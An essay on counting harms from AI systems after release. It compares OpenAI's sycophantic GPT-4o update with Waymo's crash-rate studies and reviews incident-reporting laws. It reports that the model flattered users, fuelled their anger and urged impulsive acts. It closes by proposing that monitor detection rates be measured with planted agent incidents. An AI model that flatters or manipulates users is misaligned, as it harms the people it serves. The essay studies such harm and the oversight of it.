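OpenAI's experience with an update to GPT-4o shows that a company can quickly detect a widespread fault without learning how much harm it did. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

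OpenAI had added a training reward that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check. Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it chose to trust the users' reactions over the experts' unease.

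The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Monitoring worked quickly here, probably because the fault appeared in many ordinary conversations. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many people even in a few days. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people quarrelled with a relative or made a rash decision because of the update.

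Approval ratings could not have measured the harm, since people often enjoy flattery. In its trial before release, OpenAI gave some users the new version and others the old. A better measure would have been to ask both groups a few weeks later about decisions they had made and regretted, and compare their answers. Such a survey would still have missed a small or rare effect.

### How driverless cars got a crash rate

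Driverless cars are a useful comparison because researchers can calculate a real rate of harm after release for at least one company. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55 crashes.

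The figure of 55 implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. This is strong evidence of a large difference, and collecting it took hundreds of millions of miles in service.

The main disputes concern the human baseline. Human drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises their rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

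The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, studied the reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police for only 22% of them. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

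The result depends heavily on this filter. About 18% of the reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars passed it. If Teoh and colleagues had counted every reported crash and compared the total with police reports for human drivers, Waymo's rate would have looked nearly twice as high as the human rate instead of two thirds lower.

The two analyses also differ by city. The IIHS figures cover crashes that someone would normally report to the police, while Waymo's cover crashes with any reported injury and include more recent driving.

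| City | IIHS, compared with human drivers | Waymo, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that its Austin sample was small. In San Francisco, the choice of baseline may explain part of the gap. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. If Waymo's cars spend more time on busy central streets, the IIHS comparison understates their safety advantage. But the adjustment also gives Waymo's researchers another choice that affects the result. The two analyses still agree closely on injury crashes across all cities, with reductions of 81% and 82%.

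Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes on the idea that robotaxis are* raises two further objections. Waymo's employees helped write much of the research the company cites, though Waymo replies that the papers were peer-reviewed and that it shares the raw data. The cars also did almost all their early driving in cities, whereas people do about a quarter of theirs on highways. Both analyses partly address this objection by leaving freeways out of the human figures, but their results provide no evidence about freeway driving.

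Waymo's cars also often travel empty between trips, so fewer people are inside to be injured. This probably explains little of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that crashes involving automated cars from all companies fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of that fall may have come from NHTSA raising its reporting threshold in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report some minor crashes.

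Even this rate depends on Waymo choosing to share its mileage. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors don't share their mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for them. Teoh and colleagues read every description by hand, a method they call unsustainable as the number of cars grows.

### What chatbots and agents lack

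Waymo's crash rate depends on several conditions that chatbots and agents mostly don't meet.

| Condition | Driverless cars | Chatbots and agents | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count of use | Miles, which Waymo publishes | In company logs, mostly unpublished | A duty to publish use by product and subject |
| An event that people can recognise | A collision | Often ordinary-looking text or a routine action | Classifiers, with people checking a sample |
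| A duty to report | NHTSA's order, since 2021 | Narrow laws on serious incidents | A wider duty, with public data |
| A human baseline | Police reports and road mileage | Rarely collected | Studies of people who use a pharmacist or a search engine instead |
| A visible link to the harm | The car was in the crash | The user acts later, for several reasons | Comparison groups |

Usage figures would be the easiest to supply, because companies already have them. A law could require each large provider to publish how many conversations it handles each quarter on subjects such as medicine or self-harm, without releasing the conversations themselves. For agents, it could require providers to publish the number of tasks and actions, and the kinds of systems the agents had access to.

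Current reporting laws don't provide a count of harm after release. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents from companies that supply or use high-risk systems, and from the developers of the most powerful general models. But the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. These two laws cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and don't require public disclosure. Under any of these laws, the public would probably not learn how many children fell ill because a chatbot gave their parents a wrong dose.

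A reporting duty also can't cover harm the company doesn't know about. Crashes are hard to miss, but OpenAI didn't learn until August what its agent had done in June. For agents, access to the logs of the systems they visit may matter as much as access to the developer's logs. A government portal's log could reveal an unusual request that the developer's monitor missed, if the portal's operator could tell that the request came from an agent and knew whom to contact. Rao and colleagues report that identifiers for agents aren't yet standardised.

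The human baseline and the link to the harm are harder to obtain by law, because no company's records contain them. Researchers would have to follow both people who use the chatbot and people who don't, and get their consent to see medical or financial records.

### Several counts of the same harm

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by counting one harm in several independent ways and comparing the results. Wrong doses would be a good choice, because pharmacists can recognise them and many of the people injured would seek help. The pharmacy chain could publish the number of dose questions, let an outside auditor read a random sample of the answers, and survey customers about what they did. Poison centres and hospitals in the same area could ask each patient where the dose came from.

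Suppose researchers use the logs and the survey to predict 50 injuries a year, and the hospitals find 40. That agreement would be good evidence that the method works for this kind of harm. If the hospitals found 4, either the estimate for one step in the chain was too high or most injured customers never sought treatment, and a follow-up survey could help show which. A random comparison group would show how many of the injuries would have happened anyway.

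Developers of agents could estimate how many incidents they miss by planting harmless ones. An internal team could have agents open 50 marked files they aren't permitted to read, without telling the people who monitor the agents. If the monitors find 30, they detect about 60%, so 12 detected real incidents of the same kind would suggest a true total of about 20. The range would be wide because both numbers are small. The estimate could also be too low, since real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones. Repeating the exercise every few months would show whether a rise in detected incidents came from the agents or from better detection.
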